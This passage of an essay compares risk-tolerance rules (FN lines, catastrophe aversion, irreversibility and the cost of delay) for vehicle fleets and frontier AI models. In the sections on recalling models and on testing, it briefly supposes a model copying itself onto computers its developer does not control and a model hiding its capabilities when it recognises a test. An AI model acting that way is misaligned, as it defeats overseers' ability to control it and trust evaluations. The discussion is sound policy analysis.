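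The imagined frontier model, which has the same expected deaths as the fleet, also exceeds the slope −1 line by a factor of 30,000, because that line is neutral. The fleet exceeds the steeper line by a factor of 600, and the model exceeds it by a factor of about 5 trillion. A steeper slope through the same point is looser for accidents that kill fewer than 50 people, so it would relax the limit on vehicles as well as tightening the one on frontier models.

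So anyone using these rules to defend stricter limits on frontier models than on vehicles has to explain why the line should be steep. The Dutch example supports a steep line, unlike the British one.

### From one site to a whole technology

The fleet's result is a reason to distrust the calculation rather than to ban cars. HSE warned that its criterion might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and an AI-assisted pandemic is much less like an accident at a chemical plant than either of those.

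Part of the problem is that the limit applies to each site separately, and a country has many sites. If all 1,400 British sites ran exactly at the limit, an accident that killed at least 50 people would happen somewhere in Britain about every three and a half years. With a slope of −1, the sites together could have 14 fatal accidents a year. The fleet's 300 crashes would be about 21 times that, which is still a lot but far less than 30,000 times. Most sites are well below the limit, so nobody has decided that Britain should tolerate this total. But the total shows that comparing one chemical plant with a national transport system is misleading.

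The Dutch approach deals with this more carefully by starting from the whole country. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed the rule

$$E(N) + 3\sigma(N) \le 100\beta,$$

where $E(N)$ is the country's expected deaths per year from an activity and $\sigma(N)$ is the standard deviation of the yearly toll. The factor $\beta$ depends on how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. TU Delft gives values of 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory. The standard deviation makes the rule averse, because a few enormous accidents raise it much more than many small ones with the same average.

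Suppose there are $M$ independent sites, each with a small yearly probability $p$ of an accident that kills $N$ people. The standard deviation is then about $N\sqrt{Mp}$, and it is so much larger than the average that the average hardly matters. Putting this into the rule and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \le \left(\frac{100\beta}{3\sqrt{M}}\right)^2 \frac{1}{N^2}.$$

The slope of −2 therefore comes from limiting the standard deviation. With 1,000 sites and a $\beta$ of 0.03, the constant in front is 0.001, the same as in the Dutch line for a facility. With only one site, the constant would be 1, making the limit a thousand times looser. Applying the Dutch line to frontier AI thus also assumes about a thousand independent sources of danger.

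The national rule gives much more sensible results for the fleet. If all million vehicles were in the Netherlands and their crashes were independent, the left-hand side would be 300 plus three times 17, or about 350, which is 3.5 times the limit for driving. For the imagined frontier model, counting only deaths among the 17 million Dutch, it would be about 9,800, or 98 times the limit for driving, and the limit for a danger that people haven't chosen would be lower. So a national rule with some aversion does treat the frontier model more strictly than the fleet, without making ordinary transport look wildly unacceptable. It does so because the committee chose to add three times the standard deviation, which someone without catastrophe aversion would have no reason to accept.

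### The verdict depends on how you divide the risk

A single vehicle in the fleet has a 0.0003 chance of a fatal crash each year, well below the British line of 0.01. Every vehicle would therefore be tolerable if assessed alone, even though the fleet as a whole is not. Frontier AI has the same problem, since a regulator could apply a line to each model, each company or the whole industry. If 100 models each had their own allowance, the total allowance would be 100 times larger than if they shared one.

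The obvious fix is to give narrower categories stricter limits. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. This works because the three limits can be added together.

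FN lines don't add up so neatly, which is the main complaint of Evans and Verlander (1997) in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk*. Evans and Høj (2023) restate the proof in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, and it happens to use the same numbers as the town with two faults. If the line is $1/N$, fault A, with 10 deaths at a frequency of 0.1, is exactly on it, and so is fault B, with 100 deaths at a frequency of 0.01. If each fault is just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable against the sum of their allowances, $2/N$. But the combined frequency of at least 10 deaths is 0.11, which is only 55% of the 0.2 that the combined line allows.

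This can change whether a risk counts as tolerable. If each earthquake were 50% more frequent, each fault would clearly be intolerable on its own. Assessed together, the two faults would use about 83% of the combined allowance and be tolerable, although the danger would be the same. Similarly, a company that failed separate tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons could pass a single test that covered both.

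The inconsistency arises because an FN line judges a hazard by one number,

$$v = \max_N \frac{F(N)}{C(N)},$$

where $C(N)$ is the height of the line. This is the ratio at whichever death toll is worst compared with the limit. Everything else about the curve is irrelevant. Evans and Verlander describe this as a minimax rule, meaning that it minimises the worst feature of a risk and ignores the rest. In the town, the two faults are worst at different death tolls, so combining them hides part of the danger.

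Ignoring the rest of the curve can also lead to unreasonable choices. Høj compares a hazard that can cause only one size of accident with a hazard whose curve follows a line of slope −1 from 1 death to 1,000. Both are just tolerable, but the second has 7.5 times as many expected deaths. If the curve followed the line up to 8.2 billion deaths, the ratio would be about 23.

The British line can therefore allow the more dangerous of two plants and rule out the other. Suppose one chemical plant follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths, which gives it about 0.075 expected deaths a year. At another plant, the only possible accident kills 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years, which gives it 0.0125 expected deaths a year. The first plant is tolerable and the second isn't, even though the first has six times as many expected deaths. A strongly averse regulator should object too, because with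 an exponent of 2 the first plant is about 30 times worse than the second.

### Would expected disutility work better?

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with expected disutility, or average harm. If $f(N)$ is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly $N$ people and $u(N)$ is how bad such an accident is, the total to keep down is

$$\sum_N f(N)\,u(N).$$

If $u(N) = N^{\alpha}$, this is the earlier rule with the aversion exponent. Its advantage over an FN line is that the totals for separate hazards add up. With an exponent of 1, each fault in the town contributes 1, for a total of 2. With an exponent of 1.2, they contribute about 1.6 and 2.5, for a total of about 4.1. If each hazard exactly uses up its allowance, the two together exactly use up their combined allowance, so merging or splitting them doesn't change the verdict.

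Such a limit avoids the inconsistencies of FN lines, but a regulator must still decide how much total harm to allow and how steeply concern should rise with the number of deaths, the two decisions that most affected the figures in the table. Using expected disutility requires the regulator to state those decisions openly, which seems like an advantage.

HSE admitted that FN curves have drawbacks but found them helpful "in the absence of much else". It also pointed out that adding different harms together requires weights, and that there are no generally agreed values for these. An FN chart lets officials see the whole range of possible accidents without first agreeing on weights, although a limit line drawn on the chart implies some of them.

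O'Donnell considered FN curves the generally accepted way to present societal risk, cited a 1998 reply to the critics by the risk analyst Hirst, and saw no significant disadvantages. A curve can show whether most of the expected deaths come from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which an engineer needs to know to reduce them. O'Donnell also warns, in a table of methods, that the alternative of using scores that give large accidents extra weight can lead to inconsistent decisions if people use "salami slicing" tactics, for instance by splitting a large housing estate near a chemical plant into several small planning applications.

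These replies are convincing about the curve but less convincing about the line. If officials use the line only to decide which sites to examine more closely, as they do in the Netherlands, they can notice the second chemical plant and correct the mistake. They could not make such a correction under a law that automatically banned any frontier model above the line.

### Proposals for frontier AI

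Several writers want governments to set numerical limits for AI. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, public agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. They add that such rules often arrive late. The United States, for example, introduced federal dam safety rules in 1978, after several major dams had failed. They argue that AI regulators shouldn't wait for similar failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, which standards bodies would then turn into technical rules. No major jurisdiction has yet done this, and a failure rate alone wouldn't limit societal risk.

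The proposals differ greatly in how strict they would be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an example of a risk tolerance that allows no more than a "10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the damage killed 50 people, a 10% chance would be 500 times what the British criterion tolerates from a chemical site. The 10% figure is only illustrative, and damage to infrastructure might kill nobody. Still, a company that adopted similar wording could appear to follow the practice of safety-critical industries while accepting far more risk than those industries do.

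Zamalloa-Chion wants a much stricter limit. He or she collects limits for buildings, bridges, aircraft, rockets and reactors, and argues that the tolerance for human extinction should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper. It is hard to dispute that extinction should be less likely, but the collected figures don't show how much less likely, because some are per hour, some per year and some per lifetime, and most describe a failure rather than a number of deaths. Zamalloa-Chion also worries that AI companies will give fake probabilities to regulators who demand tiny ones.

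Koessler and colleagues have the most practical proposal. They discuss FN diagrams as one way to express a limit, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. Under their proposal, a company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model could cause harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. Those capabilities would become the company's thresholds, which would have a clearer basis than today's.

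Before anyone could draw an FN line for frontier AI, they would have to settle several questions that chemical regulators rarely face:

- **Which deaths count?** The American nuclear goal for societal risk covers people within 50 miles of a plant. An AI disaster could kill people anywhere, so the limit would probably have to be global.
- **Over what period?** A yearly limit suits company planning, but a biological weapon might take several years to develop and would then fall outside it.
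- **What did the model cause?** Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm that comes directly from developing or using the model, including by criminals, and leaving out indirect effects such as harm to workers who lose their jobs.
- **Compared with what?** If a company may treat the risk from its competitors' expected models as given, every company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

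Few regulators have derived their base point from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, which has a good safety record and good statistics, and applied it to ships, measuring benefits by company revenue. This approach is a promising way to avoid the absurd result for vehicles, because a large and useful fleet would get a larger allowance than a single chemical plant. For AI, however, Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of the benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. A bigger allowance for a more valuable industry is also easier to defend when an accident could kill a small part of the population than when it could kill everyone who was supposed to benefit.

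Finally, someone would have to check that a model meets the limit. In 1992, HSE thought that the lowest failure probability anyone could justify claiming for safety-critical reactor software was about 1 in 10,000 each time the software was needed. British reactors therefore had to have a second, simpler protection system made from conventional hardware, so that safety never depended on the software alone.

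A regulator could similarly limit the steps that lead to an AI disaster. The American nuclear figures from Behrens and Özcan imply that at most one in 100 cases of core damage may lead to a large release. For AI, the first step might be a model escaping its developer's control or being stolen. If companies could keep this to once in 10,000 years, all the later defences together could fail only about once in 80 million escapes or thefts to meet the slope −1 line for extinction. Limits on the earlier steps would be much easier to check, but Koessler and colleagues warn that they are harder to set, because the regulator must decide how often to allow an event that might hurt nobody.

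## Should society give extra weight to catastrophes?

The Dutch limits for large accidents include catastrophe aversion and the British regulator's calculations leave it out, but we can't tell from this which approach is right. Philosophers and economists have looked for a moral reason to give a death more weight when other people die at the same time. The most convincing reason is that survivors may lose the hospitals, food supplies and governments they depend on. This reason can justify a lot of extra weight for a disaster that cripples a country, but it doesn't apply if nobody survives.

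### Why the grouping of deaths might not matter

The basic argument for neutrality is that a skier who died in the Kaprun fire lost no more than a driver who died alone on the same day. In *When lives are in your hands*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and colleagues (1990) ask what attitude to risk an official should adopt on society's behalf. In a 1988 text that Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, the same group found most compelling the view that officials are morally obliged to save as many lives as possible, which implies neutrality.

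Catastrophe aversion can conflict with that duty. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either ten separate deaths or a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 80 people. Preventing the accident saves eight lives in expectation, but with an aversion exponent of 1.2 it counts as much as preventing about 19 separate deaths, so a catastrophe-averse government would choose it. If the government faced 1,000 independent choices like this, its policy would lead to about 2,000 more deaths on average than preventing the separate deaths each time, and the chance that it would save at least as many lives is below 1%.

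Stefánsson notes that one of the two common defences of maximising expected utility is that people who do so can expect to do better in the long run. This defence relies on repeated gambles, but humanity has no long run if it loses a gamble with extinction. The other defence derives the rule from principles of consistent choice, so giving catastrophes no extra weight can still be defended without the first, though it loses some of its appeal for the largest risks.

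### A coin toss for two lives

Economists use social welfare functions to compare rules for public decisions. These functions score a society's prospects from the well-being of its members. Rheinberger and Treich test several of these functions on an example from the economist Peter Diamond. A coin toss decides whether two people live or die. Well-being is 1 for someone who lives and 0 for someone who dies.

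| Situation | Heads | Tails | Utilitarian score | Prioritarian score, by prospects | Prioritarian score, by outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Opposite fates | Only Person 1 lives | Only Person 2 lives | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Fixed victim | Only Person 1 lives | Only Person 1 lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being and averages the total over the two sides of the coin. A prioritarian gives more weight to people who are worse off, for example by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding. The result depends on whether the prioritarian takes the square roots before or after the toss. If they use each person's expected well-being before the toss, two people with a 50% chance of living score $\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5} = 1.41$, while a certain survivor and a certain victim score only 1.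 If they use each person's actual well-being after the toss, the average score is 1 in all three situations.

None of these rules distinguishes a shared fate from opposite fates, although a shared fate is more catastrophic. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't either, because it values every expected death equally. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that this equal valuation assumes people care only about their odds of survival. If they would pay more to avoid dying in a disaster than to avoid dying alone, an analysis based on what they would pay would no longer value those deaths equally.

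These rules are neutral because they all score each person separately and then add up the scores, so it makes no difference whether someone dies in a year when many others die. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) proves that applying one more function to society's total makes such a rule catastrophe averse if and only if the function is strictly concave, meaning that each further loss lowers the score by more. For example, if the function is the square root of average well-being, the shared fate scores 0.5 and the opposite fates score 0.71.

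The option with a fixed victim also scores 0.71. The new rule avoids the catastrophe, but it ranks condemning a particular person as no worse than choosing the victim by coin toss.

### Two doctors and a conflict with fairness

That indifference to fairness relates to a conflict Keeney identified in 1980 between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk equally. Stefánsson illustrates it with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Under one policy, Ann is certain to die. Under another, Ann and Bob each have an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have one expected death. The second is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of leaving the village with no doctor.

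Equalizing risks conflicts with avoiding catastrophes because, when two independent risks add up to a fixed total, the chance that both people die is the product of the risks, which is largest when they are equal. For the two doctors, moving from risks of 100% and 0% to 75% and 25% raises the chance of losing both from zero to about 19%, and moving to equal risks raises it to 25%. None of the rules Adler and colleagues examined both favors equal risks and avoids catastrophes.

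The village could avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which doctor dies. Ann and Bob would then have equal chances of surviving, and the village would be certain to keep one of them. This works because their risks are no longer independent, and Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that Keeney's theorem assumes independence. But the coin toss creates a different inequality, since one doctor dies and the other lives. Someone who wants equal outcomes might prefer a coin toss that kills both or neither. Stefánsson uses the same example to show how equality of outcomes conflicts with avoiding catastrophe.

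Keeney's conflict is a weaker objection to strict limits on frontier models than it might seem, because a disaster that could kill everyone already threatens everyone. Reducing its probability doesn't require anyone to take on a larger share of the risk. The conflict does arise when a company releases a new model or vehicle update to a small group first. The early users face more risk so that a hidden fault cannot hurt everyone at once.

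The example is also persuasive in large part because Ann and Bob are doctors. If they were two of a thousand doctors in a city, losing both would seem about twice as bad as losing one. In the village, losing both is more than twice as bad because the other residents would have nobody to treat them. A neutral person can also count this consequence of the deaths.

### What an averse rule gives up

A rule is separable if its rating of a policy doesn't depend on people the policy doesn't affect. Catastrophe-averse rules aren't separable. Suppose a town of 1,000 people and a lone farmer face separate disasters with the same probability, and a shelter can save one person from either. With an exponent of 1.2, saving a resident of the town counts for nearly five times as much as saving the farmer, and with an exponent of 2, it counts for 1,999 times as much. The resident and the farmer have the same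 chance of dying and as much to lose, and differ only in that 999 other people, whom the shelter can't help, would die with the resident.

A regulator must also decide which deaths to add together before applying the exponent. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If an exponent of 2 applies to the year's total, as it would in a social welfare function for the whole world, each death in the Kaprun fire counts for only about a millionth more than a death on its own. If it applies to the fire alone, each death counts for 155 times as much. For an event that kills everyone, each death counts for about 70 times as much if the exponent applies to the year's total, and 8.2 billion times as much if it applies to the event alone. The exponent is therefore meaningless without a reason to group deaths from one cause and leave out all others.

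Catastrophe-averse rules can also violate the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer an option if everyone affected prefers it. Linnerooth-Buyer, adapting an example by Nichols and Zeckhauser, describes two equally effective drugs for 1,000 patients. The first gives each patient a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, while the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all and is otherwise safe. If the second drug's risk were halved to 1 in 2,000, a patient who cares only about surviving would choose it. But a regulator who measures harm as deaths raised to the power of 1.2 would calculate an expected harm of about 2.0 for the second drug and 1.1 for the first. The regulator would therefore require the first drug, even though it gives every patient twice the risk of dying.

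Some patients might prefer the first drug because they dislike sharing a fate with the others, and then the regulator wouldn't be overruling everyone. Linnerooth-Buyer considers this dislike easier to defend ethically than the idea that lives matter more when many are lost together. The dislike would be a reason to ask patients how much extra risk they would accept to avoid a shared fate, which might be very little.

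The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society follows the axioms of expected utility and also respects the Pareto principle, it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Such a sum gives no extra weight to the fact that people share a fate, in itself. Fleurbaey argues in *Assessing risky social situations* that anyone who wants to add a preference for equality must therefore choose between rationality and the Pareto principle.

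Fleurbaey is willing to weaken the Pareto principle. When people agree to a gamble that will leave some of them badly off, they do so partly because nobody knows who will lose. A government may know exactly how many people will lose, even if it can't name them, and that information could justify overruling the agreement. Bovens and Fleurbaey's *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects* (2012) sets out several alternatives to minimising expected deaths, and Rheinberger and Treich cite it as another reply to the Pareto objection.

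This is a good defence of caring about equality, but it doesn't support catastrophe aversion. With the first drug, the government can predict that about one patient will die while the others live. With the second, all the patients share the same fate, so none ends up worse off than the others. Fleurbaey's rule replaces an unequal outcome with the equal level of well-being that would be just as good. Suppose that level is 0.25 when one person has 1 and the other has 0. Then opposite fates score 0.25, while an even chance of both having 1 or both having 0 scores 0.5. So the rule is catastrophe accepting, and Adler and colleagues report that Fleurbaey thought it might make more sense to reduce an independent risk than one that hits everyone equally.

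### Two other defences of caution

A government could also treat any outcome below some threshold as a catastrophe and refuse to risk it, instead of making each further death count for more. Stefánsson explains that this is tempting because expected utility theory implies something many people find hard to believe, which is that some chance of human extinction is small enough to accept in exchange for raising world output by 0.1%. But people regularly accept a small risk to their own lives for a small gain, for instance when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

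Peterson proved that aversion based on a threshold violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility theory. A rigid rule like maximin, which considers only the worst possible outcome, can go badly wrong. If humanity might go extinct whether or not a company releases a model, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin provides no reason to prefer a 1 in a billion risk of extinction to a 1 in 2 risk.

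A regulator could try to fix a rigid rule by ignoring very small probabilities, but Stefánsson warns that a set of chemicals can be dangerous even if the risk from each is small enough to ignore. The same problem arises if a regulator assesses frontier models one at a time.

Peterson's result does not rule out milder forms of catastrophe aversion. The exponent rule, for instance, has no threshold and can satisfy expected utility theory, though it then violates separability and sometimes the Pareto principle.

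The philosopher Lara Buchak defends caution in a different way, in a 2013 book called *Risk and Rationality*. On Buchak's view, a rational person may care about the worst outcomes of a gamble more than their probabilities would suggest, without thinking that the outcomes themselves are any worse. For a gamble with a probability $p$ of a bad outcome, its value is

$$u_{\text{bad}} + r(1-p)\,(u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}}),$$

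where $u$ is the utility of each outcome and $r$ is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If $r(q)$ is simply $q$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(q)$ is $q^2$, the person gives the good outcome less weight than its probability. This is the same as imagining two independent runs of the gamble and judging it by the worse one.

This function gives a fairly modest premium when applied to the imagined vehicle fleet and frontier model, each with 300 expected deaths a year. The worse of two years for the fleet would have about 310 deaths on average, since its toll hardly varies. For the model, two years give almost twice the chance that everyone dies, so the average is about 600. A regulator using this function would want roughly half as many expected deaths from the model as from the fleet. More cautious functions would raise the premium, but for rare events it depends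 on $r$ and not on the number of people the disaster would kill. The premium would be the same if the model could kill a million people instead of 8.2 billion, as long as the disaster was rare and the expected deaths stayed the same.

The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it can make people inconsistent over time. Someone may adopt a plan and then want to abandon it halfway, even though nothing unexpected has happened, or may pay to avoid free information. Buchak replies that it can be rational to evaluate a plan as a whole and stick to it. That reply fits a regulator less well, because a regulator is supposed to learn about new models and revise the rules. It is also unclear whose attitude to risk the regulator should adopt, because Buchak's theory allows reasonable people to have different ones.

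*Catastrophical risk* (2002) argues more broadly that theories based on expected utility may underestimate unlikely events with irreversible consequences, because society can't learn about them by experiment. This argument conflates estimating an event's probability with deciding how much weight to give it. If people can't learn how likely an event is, their estimate may be wrong, but that doesn't show that they should give the event extra weight when the estimate is right.

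### Counting what happens to the survivors

Thousands of people die and thousands lose their jobs every day without anyone calling it a catastrophe. Zeckhauser, in *Economics of Catastrophes*, suggests that catastrophes are distinctive because their losses "come as a big bundle". The bundling can matter in itself, or because people need one another's help to recover.

The signals of future trouble that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff emphasised can also be costly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, killed nobody outright but led to expensive new safety rules for the whole American nuclear industry. These costs aren't a good reason for an exponent, though, because the most informative accident may be one of the smallest. Some of the cost may also be worthwhile, if the signal leads people to fix a real danger.

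Like Høj, the engineer Michael Faber and colleagues recommend counting follow-on losses directly instead of adding a separate factor for aversion. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this implies for the exponent. Suppose a disaster in a city seriously injures three people for each person it kills. The hospitals can treat up to 600 of the injured, and 5% of those treated die, compared with 40% of those the hospitals have no room for.

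| Immediate deaths | Deaths including the injured | Total per immediate death | Exponent implied by the step from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.15 | – |
| 100 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,990 | 1.99 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 21,790 | 2.18 | 1.04 |

The exponent exceeds 1 mainly around the size of disaster that overwhelms hospitals. Below that size, a disaster ten times larger is ten times worse, and well above it the same is nearly true again. That size varies by place, because a small town might run out of beds after 20 injuries while a large region might cope with thousands. Using one exponent for events of every size would therefore give too much weight to some disasters and too little to others. A train fire that kills 155 people in a rich country probably deserves little or no extra weight on these grounds.

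Some follow-on losses become smaller when people die together. In Schelling's example of the family choosing between aircraft, flying together reduces the chance that anyone is left to grieve. A disaster that kills whole families may leave fewer bereaved people per death than one that kills the same number of strangers. A careful count would also include this effect, which could push the exponent below 1.

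Much larger disasters could destroy the institutions that normally limit the damage. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still work after a large asteroid collision, or that the Maldives could fully insure against sinking into the sea. The threat of having to pay compensation gives a company less reason to prevent a disaster if it expects no court or insurer to remain afterward. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) find a similar weakness in disaster psychology, whose models assume stable institutions and coordinated recovery. They argue that these models fit poorly with a long global loss of infrastructure, in which normal conditions don't return and people's ability to cope may break down.

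For frontier AI, the need to count later deaths is a stronger argument for strict limits than any exponent that gives extra weight to large death tolls. An attack that cut off electricity across a continent might kill few people on the first day and many more over the following months, as water, medicine and food ran out. A regulator who counted only the immediate deaths would treat it as a minor accident, whatever the exponent. But a regulator who gave catastrophes no extra weight would still require it to be very rare if they counted the later deaths.

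### How far this goes for the largest disasters

The follow-on argument can justify only limited extra weight, because a disaster can't kill more people than exist. If it kills 82 million people immediately, later deaths could raise the total at most a hundredfold, to the whole population of 8.2 billion. If it kills half the population immediately, later deaths could at most double the total. The table shows the largest exponent that follow-on deaths could justify, assuming that an ordinary single death leads to no others.

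| Immediate deaths | Largest possible total per immediate death | Largest exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 8,200 | 1.65 |
| 82 million | 100 | 1.25 |
| 820 million | 10 | 1.11 |
| 4.1 billion | 2 | 1.03 |
| 8.2 billion | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures are upper limits, since they assume that every disaster eventually leads to extinction. Realistic exponents would be lower, although survivors' poverty and fear would add to the harm. In the earlier calculation, an exponent of 1.2 reduced the frontier model's allowance from 300 expected deaths a year to 3. Follow-on deaths and hardship can't justify any of that reduction for an event that kills everyone at once, because nobody is left to suffer them.

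A regulator who accepts catastrophe aversion for its own sake still shouldn't assume that a more concentrated risk always calls for more spending on safety. Rheinberger and Treich show that, in a simple model, a catastrophe-averse government spends more on safety than a utilitarian one facing the same danger. But it may not spend more when the risk becomes more concentrated and expected deaths stay the same, because its response depends on finer details of its attitude to risk. Concentration makes the worst outcome worse, but it can also raise the chance that nothing happens and the money does no good.

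Governments also face several possible catastrophes, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when applied to them one at a time. Preventing all of them may not be worth the cost, even if preventing any one of them alone would be. Governments would therefore have to weigh a premium for AI disasters against the same premium for pandemics and nuclear war, which could kill people on a similar scale.

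For disasters that leave survivors, counting all the consequences could justify much stricter limits than the immediate deaths alone would, even without any special aversion to catastrophe. For extinction, Buchak's theory and a dislike of collective fates could still justify some extra caution, but neither gives a reason for the extra weight per death to keep growing with the number of victims. If extinction deserves far more weight than the deaths of everyone now alive, the main reason is probably the loss of all later generations. That loss would matter just as much if people died one at a time until nobody was left.

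## Does irreversibility call for tighter limits when delay has costs too?

A carmaker can take a faulty car off the road, but a company that has published a frontier model's weights can't get them back. Even someone who gives large death tolls no extra weight therefore has a reason for caution. But caution usually means delay, and people whom a model could have helped may die waiting for it.

At least three kinds of loss can be called irreversible. The first is death, which is permanent whether a robotaxi or an AI-assisted pandemic causes it, so its permanence gives no reason to treat frontier models differently from vehicles. The second is society's loss of the chance to learn from a harm and correct its cause. The third is the loss of all future generations if everyone dies. The second and third might justify treating frontier models differently.

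### Recalling a car and recalling a model

After a road crash, there is usually plenty of time to correct the cause. Suppose a bad update makes the imagined fleet of a million vehicles ten times as deadly, raising the death rate from 300 a year to 3,000. If the company takes two weeks to notice and withdraw the update, about 115 people die in that time. That would be a disaster, but the fault causes no more deaths once the cars stop, and engineers can study the crashes before the cars return. The exception is a fault or an attack that crashes much of the fleet within minutes.

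A frontier model that runs on the company's servers is similar in some ways. The company can switch it off, block a user or add a safeguard, and the change reaches everyone at once. But the company can't undo what people have already done with the model, such as releasing a pathogen.

Publishing the weights removes most of these options. Anyone can keep a copy and run it without the company's knowledge, so a recall would reach only users who cooperate. The company could publish a safer version, but a criminal would have no reason to switch to it. The same is true if someone steals the weights, or if a model copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control.

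People can also come to depend on a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once schools use language models widely, they may be unable to stop, even if it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning.

A limit based on irreversibility would therefore be stricter for publishing a model's weights than for offering the same model on a company's servers. It could be fairly loose for a small trial that the company can end at any time.

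### Why it can pay to wait for information

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while information that could change it is still arriving. The OECD lists three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or in a year. The dam would be worth $20 million in the first year and $100 million after that. A plant that grows only in the valley may yield a medicine, so the preserved valley is equally likely to be worth $180 million or nothing. A year of research will show which. Building now is worth $120 million, and never building is worth $90 million on average, so a government that ignored the research would build now.

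A government that waits will build only if the plant turns out to be useless. It gets either $100 million or $180 million, an average of $140 million. If it waited but learned nothing, its best option would be to build anyway and get $100 million. The quasi-option value is the $40 million difference, which exceeds the $20 million cost of delay.

The government in this example compares only averages, so its decision doesn't depend on risk aversion. A catastrophe-neutral regulator can therefore have the same reason to delay an irreversible step. But that reason depends on the research. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land.

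### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Suppose that releasing a frontier model a year earlier would save a million lives, perhaps through better medicine, and that the catastrophe it might cause would kill 8 billion people. If a year's delay lowers the probability of the catastrophe by $\Delta p$, it saves lives on average when

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \Delta p > 1{,}000{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta p > \frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

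To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.0125 percentage points. If the model has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, removing an eightieth of that chance is enough. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it made the model perfectly safe. The imagined frontier model that matched the vehicle fleet has a yearly risk of about 1 in 27 million, so delaying it for a year would prevent about 300 expected deaths and cause a million.

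Delay could lower the risk because engineers make the model safer, or because tests show that it is dangerous and the company cancels it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is deadly, and a year of testing would catch half of all deadly models. Waiting then prevents 40 million expected deaths. Tests can also give false alarms. If a safe model would save a million lives a year for 40 years, and false alarms lead the company to cancel one safe model in ten, this loses about 4 million lives on average. The year's delay loses another million, so the total expected loss is about 5 million lives, an eighth of the deaths prevented.

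If the company would learn nothing by waiting and the model would get no safer, a year's delay is always a mistake, and the company should either release the model now or never release it. Over 40 years, the model would save 40 million lives, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. The company should therefore release the model at once if the risk is below 0.5% and abandon it if the risk is higher.

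In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) doubts that we learn much from companies' current tests. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. These are good reasons not to take a passed test as proof of safety. But if the risk is 1%, tests that caught one in 80 deadly models and gave no false alarms would be enough to justify a year's delay.

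### Does information come from time or from use?

Some harms appear only when people use a technology, as Waymo's flood fault did. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this can turn the argument for waiting into an argument for adopting sooner. In its two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI.

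Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt it if the chance of harm was below 25%. If full use reveals the harm and people can then stop, adopting AI at once is worthwhile up to a chance of 40%. At 40%, the expected loss in the first period is 0.6, and the expected gain from using AI safely in the second is also 0.6. If nobody can reverse adoption, full use at the start is best only up to about 14%. At 20%, it is best to start with two-thirds of the economy. (These figures follow from Gans's equations for expected welfare, because two of the printed formulas contain algebra errors.)

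Reversibility thus makes a large difference, but the argument for faster adoption holds only if people can later apply what they learn from using the technology. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which people would still have that chance. No one would be left to learn from extinction, so learning by use can help prevent it only if smaller incidents come first and people take them seriously.

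Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes, regardless of how many use it. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times the sector's output. The chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

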